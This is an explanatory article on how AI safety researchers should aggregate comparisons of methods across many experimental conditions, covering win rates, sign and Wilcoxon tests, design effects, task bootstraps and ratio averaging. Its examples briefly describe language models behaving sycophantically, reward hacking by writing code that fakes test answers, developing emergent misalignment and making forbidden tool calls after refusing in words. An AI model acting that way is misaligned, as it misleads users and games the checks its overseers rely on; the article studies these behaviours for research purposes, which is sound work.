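# How safety research should aggregate comparisons of methods across many experimental conditions

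## What is there to summarise when a method is tested in many conditions?

AI safety researchers often have to choose between methods, such as two training procedures that both make a language model less inclined to deceive its users, or two monitoring tools that both catch sabotage. A test on a single model and a single task is weak evidence about which method works better, so a research team tries each method on several models, tasks and kinds of failure, and often runs each test more than once. This produces a table with dozens or hundreds of numbers. Aggregation is the step from the table to a conclusion, such as that method A works better than method B. Researchers count wins, take averages, look at the worst result or fit a statistical model, and these procedures can lead to opposite conclusions from the same table.

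### The grid of results

One example is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the facts. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) describe a model that correctly says Tyrannosaurus rex lived closer in time to humans than to Stegosaurus, then apologises and reverses its answer when the user politely expresses doubt. They define the sycophancy rate as the share of initially correct answers that become incorrect after such a challenge. The remedies they compared included a prompt instruction to stay truthful and activation steering, which shifts a model's internal signals while it produces an answer.

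The results of such a study form a grid, with methods in the columns and conditions in the rows. A condition is one combination of model, task, failure type and whatever else the experimenters vary. Genadi and colleagues ran their main comparison on two small models, Gemma-3 and Llama 3.2, with one set of 817 questions, which makes two conditions. Each cell is printed as one percentage, but it summarises results on hundreds of test items, and sometimes from several runs. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied programs that learn to play video games by trial and error. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, they write x(m,n) for the score of run n on task m. A measure of aggregate performance is then any rule that turns all the scores into one number.

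The number of conditions grows quickly when a study crosses several factors. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) crossed five models with six prompt layouts in which fictitious experts endorse a wrong answer, giving 30 conditions with 855 items in each. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026) crossed three models, two question sets, six languages and four kinds of social pressure, giving 144 conditions, and tried four remedies. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) studied AI agents that keep obeying cancelled rules stored in their memory. It used nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials for each pairing, and scored every trial under six "defense conditions". Those six (one of which is no defence at all) are the methods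 under comparison, so they belong in the columns.

Results can differ widely between conditions. Before applying any remedy, Nguyen and colleagues measured sycophancy rates from 34 to 96 per cent on the same questions, depending on the model and prompt layout. On one question set in Pokharel and Agrawal's study, the model Qwen abandoned about 10 per cent of its correct answers in Japanese and 64 per cent in English.

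### Effects and estimands

An effect is the difference in outcome between two methods, or between a method and no intervention, in one condition. How much effects vary across conditions can depend on which comparison is used. In the study by Genadi and colleagues, steering the model's attention heads raised the share of correct answers after a challenge from 42.6 to 53.6 per cent on Gemma-3 and from 37.2 to 49.3 per cent on Llama 3.2. Compared with no intervention, the effects were nearly equal, at 11.0 and 12.1 percentage points. The truthfulness instruction reached 48.1 and 48.2 per cent, so steering's lead over the instruction was 5.5 points on Gemma-3 and 1.1 points on Llama 3.2.

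These comparisons are paired, because both methods are tested on the same model and the same questions. Pairing helps because some questions are hard for both methods, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates the effect for a set of 164 programming problems on which models score around 50 per cent. If an analyst treats the two sets of answers as unrelated samples, the gap between two models has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

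Differences in difficulty between conditions can cancel in the same way when methods are compared, but only if every method is tested in every condition and the conditions are weighted the same way for each method. If some combinations are missing, a method tested mostly in easy conditions will look good for that reason alone.

An estimand is the exact quantity that an analyst wants a summary to estimate, including the population of conditions it refers to. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, applies the term to public rankings of AI agents, where one published score can stand for several quantities. For sycophancy, one estimand would be the average reduction over the 30 conditions of Nguyen and colleagues, weighted equally. Another would be the reduction among Spanish-speaking users of a medical chatbot. That chatbot is a target setting, a situation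 in which people will use the method, whether or not anyone has tested it there. The two quantities may differ greatly, so a precise estimate of one may be a poor estimate of the other.

### Test items, training seeds and conditions

Numbers in a grid vary for three reasons, and each of them limits a different claim.

The first source of variation is the test items, which published error bars usually cover. Wang imagines two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions and get 50 and 52 right. With another 100 questions of the same sort, either score could easily move by 5, so the gap of 2 carries almost no information. A language model may also answer the same question differently on a second try. Averaging over many tries removes that variation, but not the variation from the choice of questions. Variation among items limits how confidently we can claim that a method does better on questions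 of this kind, for these trained models in this condition.

Many safety methods involve training, so their results can also depend on the seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, such as the order in which a model sees its training data. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two language models further on harmless instructions, five times for each dataset, changing only the seed. They then sent every resulting model the same 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the same training recipe produced a model that fulfilled 73 per cent of the requests with one seed and 82 per cent with another, though the gap was partly due to randomness in the answers themselves. A team that trained only one model per method could mistake such a nine-point gap for an effect of the method.

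Error bars computed from test items don't account for variation between training runs, because resampling the test questions leaves the trained models fixed, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) puts the item error of a 1,000-question test at plus or minus 3.4 points and the variation between training runs at roughly twice that. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports that a larger training set produced an improvement with an item-based interval that excluded zero, but the improvement disappeared after retraining with three new seeds.

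The seed's contribution to the variance has to be measured case by case. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, compared training data in which 1.21 per cent of the images were unsafe with data that contained none. For each dataset, it reports five training runs, each tested with five seeds for generating images. The training seed accounted for 6 per cent of the variance with the first dataset and 55 per cent with the second. The intervals for the average rate of unsafe output were 21.5 to 22.1 per cent for the first dataset and 16.7 to 18.8 per cent for the second. The second interval is too narrow. Its width matches a calculation that treats all 25 measurements as independent, but they came from only five trained models. Given the reported variance shares, accounting for this would roughly double the width, and the two intervals would still not overlap. The unit of replication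 here is the trained model, because the claim depends on repeating the training independently, and generating more images from the same five models does not do that.

The number of training seeds limits how well a study can support the claim that a training recipe works, rather than just one model it produced. But more seeds or more items can't show that the recipe would work on another model, in another language or against another kind of failure. That claim depends on variation among conditions. Pokharel and Agrawal found that a flat contradiction from the user made GPT 5.4 mini abandon 39 per cent of its correct answers on one question set, while the three other kinds of pressure each made it abandon at most 17 per cent. Llama was most vulnerable to emotional appeals. Testing only emotional appeals would not have revealed GPT's vulnerability to contradiction, however many questions the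 test included.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, put the same point into a formula. They analysed about 30,000 runs of AI agents on nine benchmarks. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. If t is the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds, the noise in a ranking of the underlying models is

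V₁/t + V₂/s + V₃/(t × s)

Here V₁ measures how far models differ in which tasks suit them, V₂ how far they differ in which scaffolds suit them, and V₃ the remaining variation. With infinitely many tasks, the first and last terms vanish, but V₂/s does not change. The benchmarks had 33 to 307 tasks but only two or three scaffolds each. Hardy and colleagues calculate that adding unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most about 0.10. The same data gave reliabilities of 0.94 or more for rankings of complete systems, meaning each model with the scaffold it was tested in, but 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models.

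### A fixed grid or a sample

Variation among conditions counts as uncertainty only when the grid is meant to support conclusions about conditions that weren't tested. A company that runs its chatbot in six languages and has tested all six may want only a description of those six. Its grid is fixed, and the remaining uncertainty comes from items and seeds. A researcher who tests six languages to draw conclusions about languages in general is treating them as a sample, and has to allow for the chance that six others would have given a different result.

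Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for test questions in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in the test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs wider intervals, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the work. Agarwal and colleagues found the same contrast for whole tasks. They computed intervals for scores on 55 Atari games, first by resampling the training runs within each game and then by resampling the games as well. The intervals were much wider when they also resampled the games, which allows for a different selection of games.

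A grid of conditions can be treated as a sample, but it isn't necessarily a random one. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), on the role of chance in leaderboards, cautions that the tasks in a released benchmark need not be random draws from the population they stand for. Safety researchers usually choose conditions that are available and practical to test. Nguyen and colleagues tested only models with eight billion parameters, because their way of tracing an answer back to words in the prompt is too slow on larger ones. Four of their five models belong to the Llama family. Their steering method lowered sycophancy in all 30 conditions, which is strong evidence about models of that size and kind under pressure from fictitious experts, but at best a reason to test the method on much larger models.

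### One table, three verdicts

Summaries can disagree even without noise or missing data. Suppose two methods, A and B, have been tried in six conditions, and the following invented rates of misbehaviour are exact.

| Condition | Method A (%) | Method B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 | 38 | 12 |

Lower scores are better. A beats B by one point in each of five conditions and loses by 26 points in the sixth. B therefore has the lower mean, 7.5 per cent against 11.0, and the better worst case, 12 per cent against 38. The figures in the table contain no random error, so more test items or seeds would not change them, and someone has to decide which of these quantities matters.

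There are four kinds of summary available. Win counts show how often one method beats another, regardless of the margin. Averages and distributions of relative error (the error as a proportion of the true value) show how large the differences or errors typically are. Worst-case reporting shows how badly a method did in the least favourable condition tested. Hierarchical models treat the effects in separate conditions as draws from a common distribution, and estimate both the average effect and how much the effect in a new condition might differ from it.

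## Does winning in most conditions show that a method works?

A win count is the simplest way to summarise a grid. In the table above, method A beats method B in five of six conditions, a win rate of 83 per cent. Whether this is a good reason to choose A depends on how large the wins and losses are, and on how much independent evidence the six conditions provide.

### Four ways to count wins

The win rate is the share of conditions in which one method does better than another. When the methods sometimes tie, a common convention gives each of them half a win:

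win rate of A over B = (wins of A + ½ × ties) / number of conditions

If each tie counts as half a win for each method, the two win rates always add up to 1. Some researchers drop the ties instead, so the result describes only the conditions in which the methods differed. If 90 of 100 conditions are ties and method A wins eight of the other ten, its win rate is 53 per cent when ties count as half a win and 80 per cent when they are dropped.

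Sign consistency is the share of runs in which an intervention moves the outcome in the desired direction. It is a win rate against doing nothing, counted over runs. If Δ is the change in the rate of misbehaviour after the intervention, then

sign consistency = (number of runs with Δ < 0) / (number of runs)

A run with no change counts against the intervention under this definition.

A mean win rate compares one method with a pool of rivals. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, used it to compare calibration methods, which adjust a classifier's stated probabilities so that, for example, about 80 per cent of the cases it rates at 80 per cent turn out to be positive. Their benchmark has nearly 2,000 experiments, each pairing a dataset with a model. With k methods, the win rate of method i in one experiment is

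wᵢ = (number of rivals j with sᵢ > sⱼ) / (k − 1)

where s is the score and higher is better. The average of wᵢ over all experiments is the mean win rate. The inequality is strict, so a tie gives neither method any credit. Near-ties cause trouble too. In one comparison, three versions of a method had the same prediction error to the fifth decimal place, and their win rates still differed, because something had to decide each near-tie.

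Berta and colleagues interpret the mean win rate as an estimate of the probability that the method beats a randomly chosen rival from the benchmark in a new experiment. This interpretation is easy to understand, but it assumes that the new experiment resembles the old ones, and the win rate can change when somebody adds or removes a rival.

The probability of improvement is for studies with several runs of each method on each task. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it in their work on programs that play video games. For one task, it compares every run of A with every run of B:

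P(A better than B) = (pairs in which A's run is better + ½ × tied pairs) / (runs of A × runs of B)

Suppose A's three runs on a task give misbehaviour rates of 4, 9 and 11 per cent and B's give 6, 9 and 12. A's run has the lower rate in five of the nine possible pairs and ties in one. A tie counts as half, so the probability of improvement on that task is 5.5/9, or 0.61. The final figure is the average of these probabilities over all tasks.

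### What a win count ignores

All four measures use only the order of two results, so a safety team can combine a task scored as a percentage of harmful answers with one scored from 0 to 10 without deciding how many percentage points equal one point on the other scale. Extreme results also can't dominate. In the table above, A's 26-point loss in the sixth condition counts as one loss, as would an 80-point loss.

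A win rate ignores the size of each effect, so a method that wins in most conditions can still do great harm in the rest. Berta and colleagues point out that a narrow win counts as much in the ranking as a large one, so they also report average improvements. On 13 experiments with image classifiers, a method called Platt scaling had the highest mean win rate. Another, Venn-Abers, came fourth by win rate but first by average improvement, reducing squared prediction error by 0.0348, against 0.0339 for Platt scaling. That lead is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so it is weak evidence that Venn-Abers is better. Averages also give more weight to experiments with large initial errors.

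### Tests for win counts

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) set out a standard way to test such results. It recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two methods and the Friedman test for comparing more than two. It also describes the sign test, which is simpler but less able to detect a real difference.

The sign test treats each condition as a coin toss. If neither method is better, each should win about half the time. Six tosses have 64 possible outcomes, of which seven contain five or more heads and another seven contain five or more tails. So if the methods were equally likely to win, a result at least as lopsided as A's five wins in six, in either direction, would have a probability of 14/64 (p = 0.22). Six wins in six would give p = 0.03. Demšar suggested splitting ties evenly between the methods, since a tie is evidence that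 they are equally good.

The Wilcoxon test makes some use of the size of the differences. It ranks them from smallest to largest, ignoring direction, and then adds up the ranks in favour of each method. In our table, A's five one-point wins share ranks 1 to 5, so each gets the average rank of 3, and B's single 26-point win gets rank 6. The totals favour A by 15 to 6, with an exact p of 0.53. B's large win counts for more than it does in the sign test, but only as the largest of six differences, so its rank would still be 6 if B had won by 2 points.

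For three or more methods, the Friedman test ranks all the methods within each condition, with rank 1 for the best, and then averages each method's ranks. With N conditions, k methods and average ranks R₁ to Rₖ, the test statistic is

χ² = [12N / (k(k + 1))] × [R₁² + … + Rₖ² − k(k + 1)²/4]

Large values mean the average ranks differ more than chance would explain. The test in effect compares mean win rates, because without ties a method with average rank R among k methods has a mean win rate of (k − R)/(k − 1). With only two methods, it is equivalent to an approximate sign test.

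A significant Friedman result shows only that some methods differ. Demšar's procedure then compares pairs of methods with a follow-up test, such as the Nemenyi test, which sets the minimum gap in average rank for a significant difference. For seven methods in 20 conditions, that gap is about two places, or 0.34 in mean win rate. Berta and colleagues applied both tests to their benchmarks. All these tests assume that the conditions are independent.

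### The consistency-training study

A study from the UK AI Security Institute shows what sign consistency can and can't establish. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) examines a family of methods that train a language model to give similar outputs to related inputs. Developers like these methods because they need few or no human-written answers. But a model can be consistently wrong or dishonest, so the training might strengthen bad behavior the model already has.

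Africa and Mani worked with 108 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a particular failure so that researchers can test remedies on them. They started from seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and induced four types of failure:

- **Reward hacking:** the model exploits flaws in how its work is graded, for instance by writing code that produces the expected test answers without solving the problem.
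- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow kind of bad material, such as risky financial advice, leads to bad behaviour on unrelated subjects.
- **Spurious correlations:** the model relies on a misleading cue, such as a link between the word "ambiance" and a restaurant's rating.
- **Sycophancy:** the model confirms a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

They then applied seven methods. Five have the model write its own training answers and differ mainly in how they produce or select them. For example, one picks the answer the model rated most probable, and another asks the model to improve its first draft. The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one neutral and one with a cue that invites the failure. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to give the same answer to both prompts, and activation consistency training (ACT) trains it to produce the same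 internal signals for both. In each run, they measured Δ, the change in the misbehaviour rate. They ran five seeds for each of the smaller models and one for each of the two 70-billion-parameter models.

Africa and Mani chose sign consistency as their main measure because the effects varied so much that the standard deviation across runs was often larger than the mean. Their example is a method called diverse decoding, which reduced reward hacking on the smaller models by 27.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6. About a fifth of those runs got worse.

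That justifies reporting the share of runs that got worse, but not putting the mean second. The standard deviation describes how much individual runs differ, and the uncertainty of their average is smaller. With 25 independent runs, the standard error would be 28.6/√25, or 5.7 points, and a mean reduction of 27.7 would be almost five standard errors from zero.

The results by failure type were as follows. The p-values come from sign tests against 50 per cent.

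| Failure type | Runs | Runs that improved | Share | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 175 | 111 | 63% | 0.0005 |
| Emergent misalignment | 160 | 115 | 72% | 0.00000003 |
| Spurious correlations | 173 | 86 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Sycophancy | 174 | 43 | 25% | 0.00000000002 |

The study's stated size is 602 runs, but these totals add up to 682. The most likely reason is that the 602 figure includes 80 runs for ACT and BCT together, while the detailed results have 80 for each.

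Africa and Mani conclude that consistency training tends to suppress unstable failures, such as reward hacking, and strengthen stable ones, such as sycophancy. The results for ACT and BCT, with 20 runs in each cell, show the largest effects. The figures in brackets are mean changes in percentage points.

| Failure type | ACT: share improved | BCT: share improved |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 100% (−55.2) | 95% (−48.5) |
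| Emergent misalignment | 95% (−17.2) | 95% (−17.5) |
| Spurious correlations | 30% (+9.5) | 70% (−13.2) |
| Sycophancy | 10% (+18.8) | 35% (+10.0) |

Reward hacking fell in 63 per cent of runs overall, but that figure combines three very different results. ACT and BCT reduced reward hacking in 39 of 40 runs. The other five methods reduced it in 72 of 125 runs (58 per cent) on the smaller models, and in none of the ten runs on the 70-billion-parameter models, where it rose by 23 points on average. The overall figure would therefore mislead a developer of a large model, though ten runs on two closely related models are too few to establish how these five methods affect large models in general.

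The 50 per cent for spurious correlations has a similar problem, because a share of 50 per cent can mean that an intervention does nothing or that it helps and harms equally often. ACT usually made this failure worse and BCT usually made it better, while the other methods improved nine of the ten runs on the largest models. Africa and Mani describe the 50 per cent as near-perfect neutrality, which hides these differences.

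Counting wins also hides large differences in the size of the effect. On the smaller models, the five methods that generate training answers reduced reward hacking in 58 per cent of cases and emergent misalignment in 61 per cent, but the mean reductions were 9.1 and 1.8 percentage points. Part of this gap arises because there was less emergent misalignment to remove: its starting rate averaged 18 per cent, against 76 per cent for reward hacking. In a further experiment, where a separate model chose the training answers, emergent misalignment fell in 15 of 20 runs. This result passes a sign test at the 5 per cent level, but the average reduction was only half a percentage point.

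One clear advantage of counting wins is that the result can stay stable when arbitrary scoring choices change. A language model measured emergent misalignment by giving each answer an alignment score from 0 to 100, and answers below 30 counted as misaligned. When Africa and Mani repeated the analysis for 75 runs with cut-offs from 20 to 40, the share of runs that improved stayed between 96 and 99 per cent, while the mean reduction in misalignment ranged from 1.6 to 6.7 points.

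A win against no intervention also doesn't show why the outcome improved. As a control, Africa and Mani trained models on their own most likely answers, without checking or selecting for consistency. This reduced reward hacking in 70 per cent of 20 runs and emergent misalignment in 80 per cent, so much of the benefit may come from any similar further training. For sycophancy, the control improved only 30 per cent of runs, yet the mean rate fell by 0.7 points, and neither result differs significantly from no effect.

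The most lopsided count in the study comes from StrongREJECT, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, scored from 0 (safest) to 1. After consistency training, the score got worse in 489 of 494 runs, but the mean rose only from 0.003 to 0.113. The models started so close to zero that almost any change had to be an increase, so 50 per cent is the wrong benchmark for "no effect" here. The increase is still a warning, because an average of 0.113 means that some harmful requests succeeded that would have failed before. One passage in an appendix contradicts the main text by treating the increase as an improvement in safety. Reading the scale backwards in this way would count the 99 per cent of runs that got worse as successes.

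### How many independent observations are there?

The p-values in the first of these tables are calculated as if every run were independent. But the 175 runs on reward hacking involve only seven models, four of which belong to the Llama 3.1 family. They also start from only 27 model organisms, because the researchers applied several methods to each one. If something about a model makes reward hacking easy to remove, most runs on that model will improve, and 25 such runs contain much less information than 25 runs on different models.

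Survey statisticians have a formula for this. Suppose that there are m runs on each model and that the results of any two runs on the same model have a correlation of ρ (rho). The variance of the overall average is then larger than it would be with independent runs by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective number of independent observations. This equals the number of runs when ρ is 0 and falls to the number of models when ρ is 1, because all the runs on one model then have the same result.

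Africa and Mani don't report the correlation, so this calculation assumes a ρ of 0.3. With 175 runs on seven models, m is 25. The design effect would then be 1 + 24 × 0.3 = 8.2, and the 175 runs would be worth about 21 independent ones. The table below repeats the sign tests with 21 observations and roughly the same shares.

| Failure type | Share improved | p if all runs are independent | p with 21 effective runs |
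|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | 0.0005 | 0.38 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | 0.00000003 | 0.08 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | 0.00000000002 | 0.03 |

The conclusion about sycophancy still holds, but the evidence that these methods reduce reward hacking in general does not. Even a correlation of 0.1 would make the 63 per cent result non-significant. The real runs were also spread unevenly, with about 33 on each smaller model and five on each of the largest. At a correlation of 0.3, this would lower the effective number further, to about 17.

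A correlation of this size is plausible because the results clearly depended on which model was trained. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points across 25 runs on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but the average change was −0.2 points across 25 runs on the version trained to follow instructions.

More seeds would not solve the problem. As m grows, the effective number approaches the number of models divided by ρ, or 7/0.3, which is about 23. Only more models can raise it much above that. The model is therefore the unit of replication for a claim about language models in general. With seven models, a sign test gives p = 0.016 if all seven improve and p = 0.125 if six do.

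The strong results for ACT and BCT are less vulnerable. Reward hacking fell in 39 of 40 runs, so it must have fallen in most runs on every model tested. But with 20 runs per method and five seeds for each small model, these results appear to cover only about four models. If all four improved, a sign test across models would give a p-value of 0.125. The mean reductions of about 50 points are better evidence than the number of wins.

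### Using the task as the unit of replication

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) dealt with repeated runs by making the task the unit of replication. The benchmark tests language models that can process images and are used to control robots. Each of its eleven tasks combines a harmless instruction with a danger in the scene. In one, the robot has to put away a knife, and the only free space is a child's toy box. Each task comes in six versions, from a chat question about an imagined robot to direct control of a simulated arm. Six models each attempted every version ten times.

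The share of episodes with an unsafe action rose from 14 per cent in chat (93 of 660) to 47 per cent in the simulator (301 of 640). That is an increase of 33 points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 28 to 38 if all 1,300 episodes are treated as independent. They are not independent, because a model's ten attempts at a task differ only through randomness in its output, and all the episodes of a task share its design.

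Alt therefore used a bootstrap over tasks. Each round draws eleven tasks at random from the original eleven, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all the episodes of each task together. Alt calculated the increase for each of 10,000 rounds. The middle 95 per cent of the results runs from 22 to 43 points, an interval about twice as wide as the one that ignores tasks. Bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow with so few tasks, so Alt also calculated a more cautious interval from the eleven differences, which runs from 21 to 48 points.

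The accompanying exact sign-flip test uses the average difference between chat and simulator for each of the eleven tasks. If the setting made no difference, each average would be equally likely to have the opposite sign. The test therefore calculates the mean for all 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations of signs, and p is the share of combinations whose mean is at least as far from zero as the real one. Unsafe actions increased in all eleven tasks, so only the real combination and the one with every sign reversed count, and p is 2/2,048, or about 0.001. This is the smallest p the test can give with eleven tasks, however many episodes there are.

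Unlike the sign test, the sign-flip test uses the size of each difference. For methods A and B in the invented table, it gives a p of 1, because every combination of signs produces a gap in means at least as large as the observed one. Size also matters in SayDo, where the danger rose in all eleven tasks but by very different amounts. In two tasks, the number of unsafe episodes out of 60 rose by only one, from 2 to 3 and from 29 to 30, while in the knife task it rose from 1 to 35.

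Whether a test compares episodes or tasks can change its conclusion. In one version of SayDo, the model writes a complete plan in advance. In the next, it issues one command at a time and reads a text report after each. Unsafe actions were 6.6 points more frequent in the second version. A standard test on individual episodes would give a p of about 0.01, but the test on tasks gives 0.47, because unsafe actions increased in some tasks and decreased in others. Unsafe episodes rose from 9 to 50 in a task about a picture of a mug, and fell from 48 to 14 in one about lighting a candle under a curtain. These results are good evidence that the change of version matters in some of these tasks, but hardly any evidence that it makes models less safe in tasks of this kind generally.

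Resampling tasks still doesn't support a claim about other models. Alt notes that the intervals apply only to the six models tested and neither the tasks nor the models are a random sample. The increase from chat to simulator was 65 points for the three models with public weights, and the other three showed no measurable increase.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tests whether AI agents that refuse a harmful request in words also refrain from carrying it out with their tools, such as database queries. Cartagena and Teixeira gave six models seven scenarios in each of six fields, including finance and law, with two wordings of each request. They ran every configuration three times and pooled the runs. They also varied the standing instructions, and adding a safety reminder raised the share of interactions without a forbidden tool call from 31 to 73 per cent for GPT-5.2.

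Cartagena and Teixeira compared three sets of instructions for each of the six models, making 18 comparisons with about 252 pooled interactions on each side. They corrected for the number of tests by lowering the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.0028, and 16 of the 18 differences were significant. They acknowledge that the three runs of a configuration are correlated and that their test therefore understates the standard errors. As a check, they kept one randomly chosen run per configuration, which left about 84 interactions on each side. Thirteen of the 16 differences remained significant, including the benefit of the safety reminder for all six models.

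This check makes the main finding credible for scenarios like those tested. It removes the correlation between repeated runs, but not the correlation between scenarios from the same field. Fields differ: under the standard instructions, the average share of safe interactions was 20 per cent in education and 56 per cent in employment. For a claim about new fields, the unit of replication would be the field, and there are only six. Even if all six moved in the same direction, a sign test or a sign-flip test could not give a p-value below 0.03, which is well above the corrected threshold.

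Pairing works in the other direction. Every scenario appears under all three sets of instructions, and a test for unrelated samples ignores this advantage. Averaging the runs within each scenario and then comparing those averages in pairs would deal with both problems. A hierarchical model can do the same while also estimating how strongly the runs are correlated.

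## How should relative errors and relative improvements be combined?

Unlike a win count, an average uses the size of each effect, but it only makes sense if the results share a scale. Even when every result is a percentage, a fall from 2 to 1 per cent counts as much in an average as a fall from 40 to 39 per cent, although the first is a relative reduction of 50 per cent and the second only 2.5 per cent. Researchers therefore often divide each result by a baseline, such as the result without intervention, before combining conditions.

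### Ratios, log ratios and headroom

If method A misbehaves at rate a in some condition and method B at rate b, then

error ratio = a / b

A ratio of 0.5 means that A misbehaves half as often as B. Ratios are lopsided: halving the rate gives 0.5, which is half a unit below 1, while doubling it gives 2, a full unit above. Taking the logarithm corrects this:

log ratio = ln(a / b) = ln a − ln b

Halving the error gives a natural log ratio of −0.69, and doubling it gives +0.69. Swapping the two methods changes only the sign, and the units cancel. *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (2018) lists both as useful properties.

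Ratios also serve to score forecasts. If f is the forecast of a rate and o is the outcome, then

symmetric multiplicative error = the larger of f/o and o/f

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) scores forecasts of how often OpenAI's models would misbehave after release by the factor by which each forecast is wrong, so a forecast of double the true rate and a forecast of half the true rate both score 2. Percentage error is more familiar, but it can't exceed 100 per cent for a forecast that is too low and has no limit for one that is too high, so a forecaster judged on it has a reason to guess low. *Measures of model performance based on the log accuracy ratio* (Morley, Brito and Welling, 2018) proposes a measure based on the absolute log ratio to address drawbacks of existing measures, and tries it on models of the Earth's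 radiation belts.

The symmetric error ignores direction, so it can't show bias. If one forecast is double the true value and another is half the true value, the average symmetric error is 2, but the log ratios of forecast to true value average zero. A safety team needs both figures, because forecasts that are always half the true value are more dangerous than forecasts that miss in either direction.

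When a higher score is better and 1 is perfect, researchers often report how much of the remaining gap a method closes. If the score rises from y₀ to y₁, then

share of headroom gained = (y₁ − y₀) / (1 − y₀)

A rise in score from 60 to 80 per cent gains half the headroom, the distance between the old score and 100 per cent. The failure rate is 1 minus the score, so the share of headroom gained equals 1 − (1 − y₁)/(1 − y₀), or 1 minus the ratio of the new failure rate to the old one. Problems with averaging error ratios therefore also affect averages of this share.

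### How the baseline can change the winner

Suppose that methods C and D have these invented rates of misbehaviour in two conditions:

| Condition | Method C (%) | Method D (%) | D/C | C/D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Arithmetic mean | 21 | 13 | 1.75 | 1.17 |
| Geometric mean | 8.9 | 11.0 | 1.22 | 0.82 |

With C as the baseline, D's average ratio is 1.75, so D looks 75 per cent worse. With D as the baseline, C's average ratio is 1.17, so C looks 17 per cent worse. Each method looks worse when the other is the baseline because the arithmetic mean gives the most weight to whichever ratio is above 1.

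Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warned computer engineers about this mistake and recommended the geometric mean for results that have been divided by a baseline. For n ratios it is

geometric mean = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

or, equivalently, the exponential of the average log ratio. In the table it is 1.22 in one direction and 0.82 in the other, and these are reciprocals, so C wins either way. No choice of baseline can change this. The geometric mean of D/C is the geometric mean of D's rates divided by that of C's. If both methods are first divided by some third method, its rates appear in both halves of the comparison and cancel.

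But consistency doesn't make the answer right for every purpose. With 100 trials in each condition, C would misbehave 42 times and D 26 times, yet C has the better geometric mean. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, made this objection to Fleming and Wallace, calling their measure "consistently wrong". Smith argued that a computer's owner cares about the total time it needs for a given set of programs. Using Fleming and Wallace's own data for three processors and two programs, he showed that processor Y was the slowest by weighted average time (38 units, against 28 and 32) but the fastest by weighted geometric mean (23.0, against 26.4 and 30.3). He advised adding up the times before dividing by a baseline. For C and D, this gives 42/26, or 1.62, with D as the baseline and 26/42, or 0.62, with C as the baseline, so D is better in both cases.

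The dispute is about which quantity to estimate. The geometric mean describes a typical proportional difference and gives every condition equal weight, however common misbehaviour is there. The ratio of totals describes the proportional difference in the number of incidents, so conditions with high rates of misbehaviour dominate it.

The six-condition table in the opening section shows how much these summaries can differ. The ratios of A's rate to B's are 0.80, 0.83, 0.75, 0.90, 0.88 and 3.17. Their geometric mean is 1.04, which slightly favours B, but their median is 0.85, which favours A. The ratio of the two average rates is 11.0/7.5, or 1.47, which strongly favours B.

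The median depends only on the two middle ratios, 0.83 and 0.88, so it would be the same whether A's rate in the sixth condition were 13 per cent or 100 per cent. The geometric mean does change with that rate, but on a logarithmic scale. The log ratios from A's five wins add up to −0.93 and its one loss adds +1.15, so the total is just above zero and B wins narrowly. A would win on the geometric mean if its rate in the sixth condition were below about 30 per cent, but on the average rate only if it were below 17 per cent.

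### Ratios of rare events

Safety researchers often study behaviour that is rare, at least after an intervention, which makes ratios unstable. Suppose one method produces one failure in 1,000 trials and another produces three. The ratio is 3, but a difference of two failures could easily be due to chance. If a method produces no failures, the ratio is either zero, which makes the whole geometric mean zero, or undefined.

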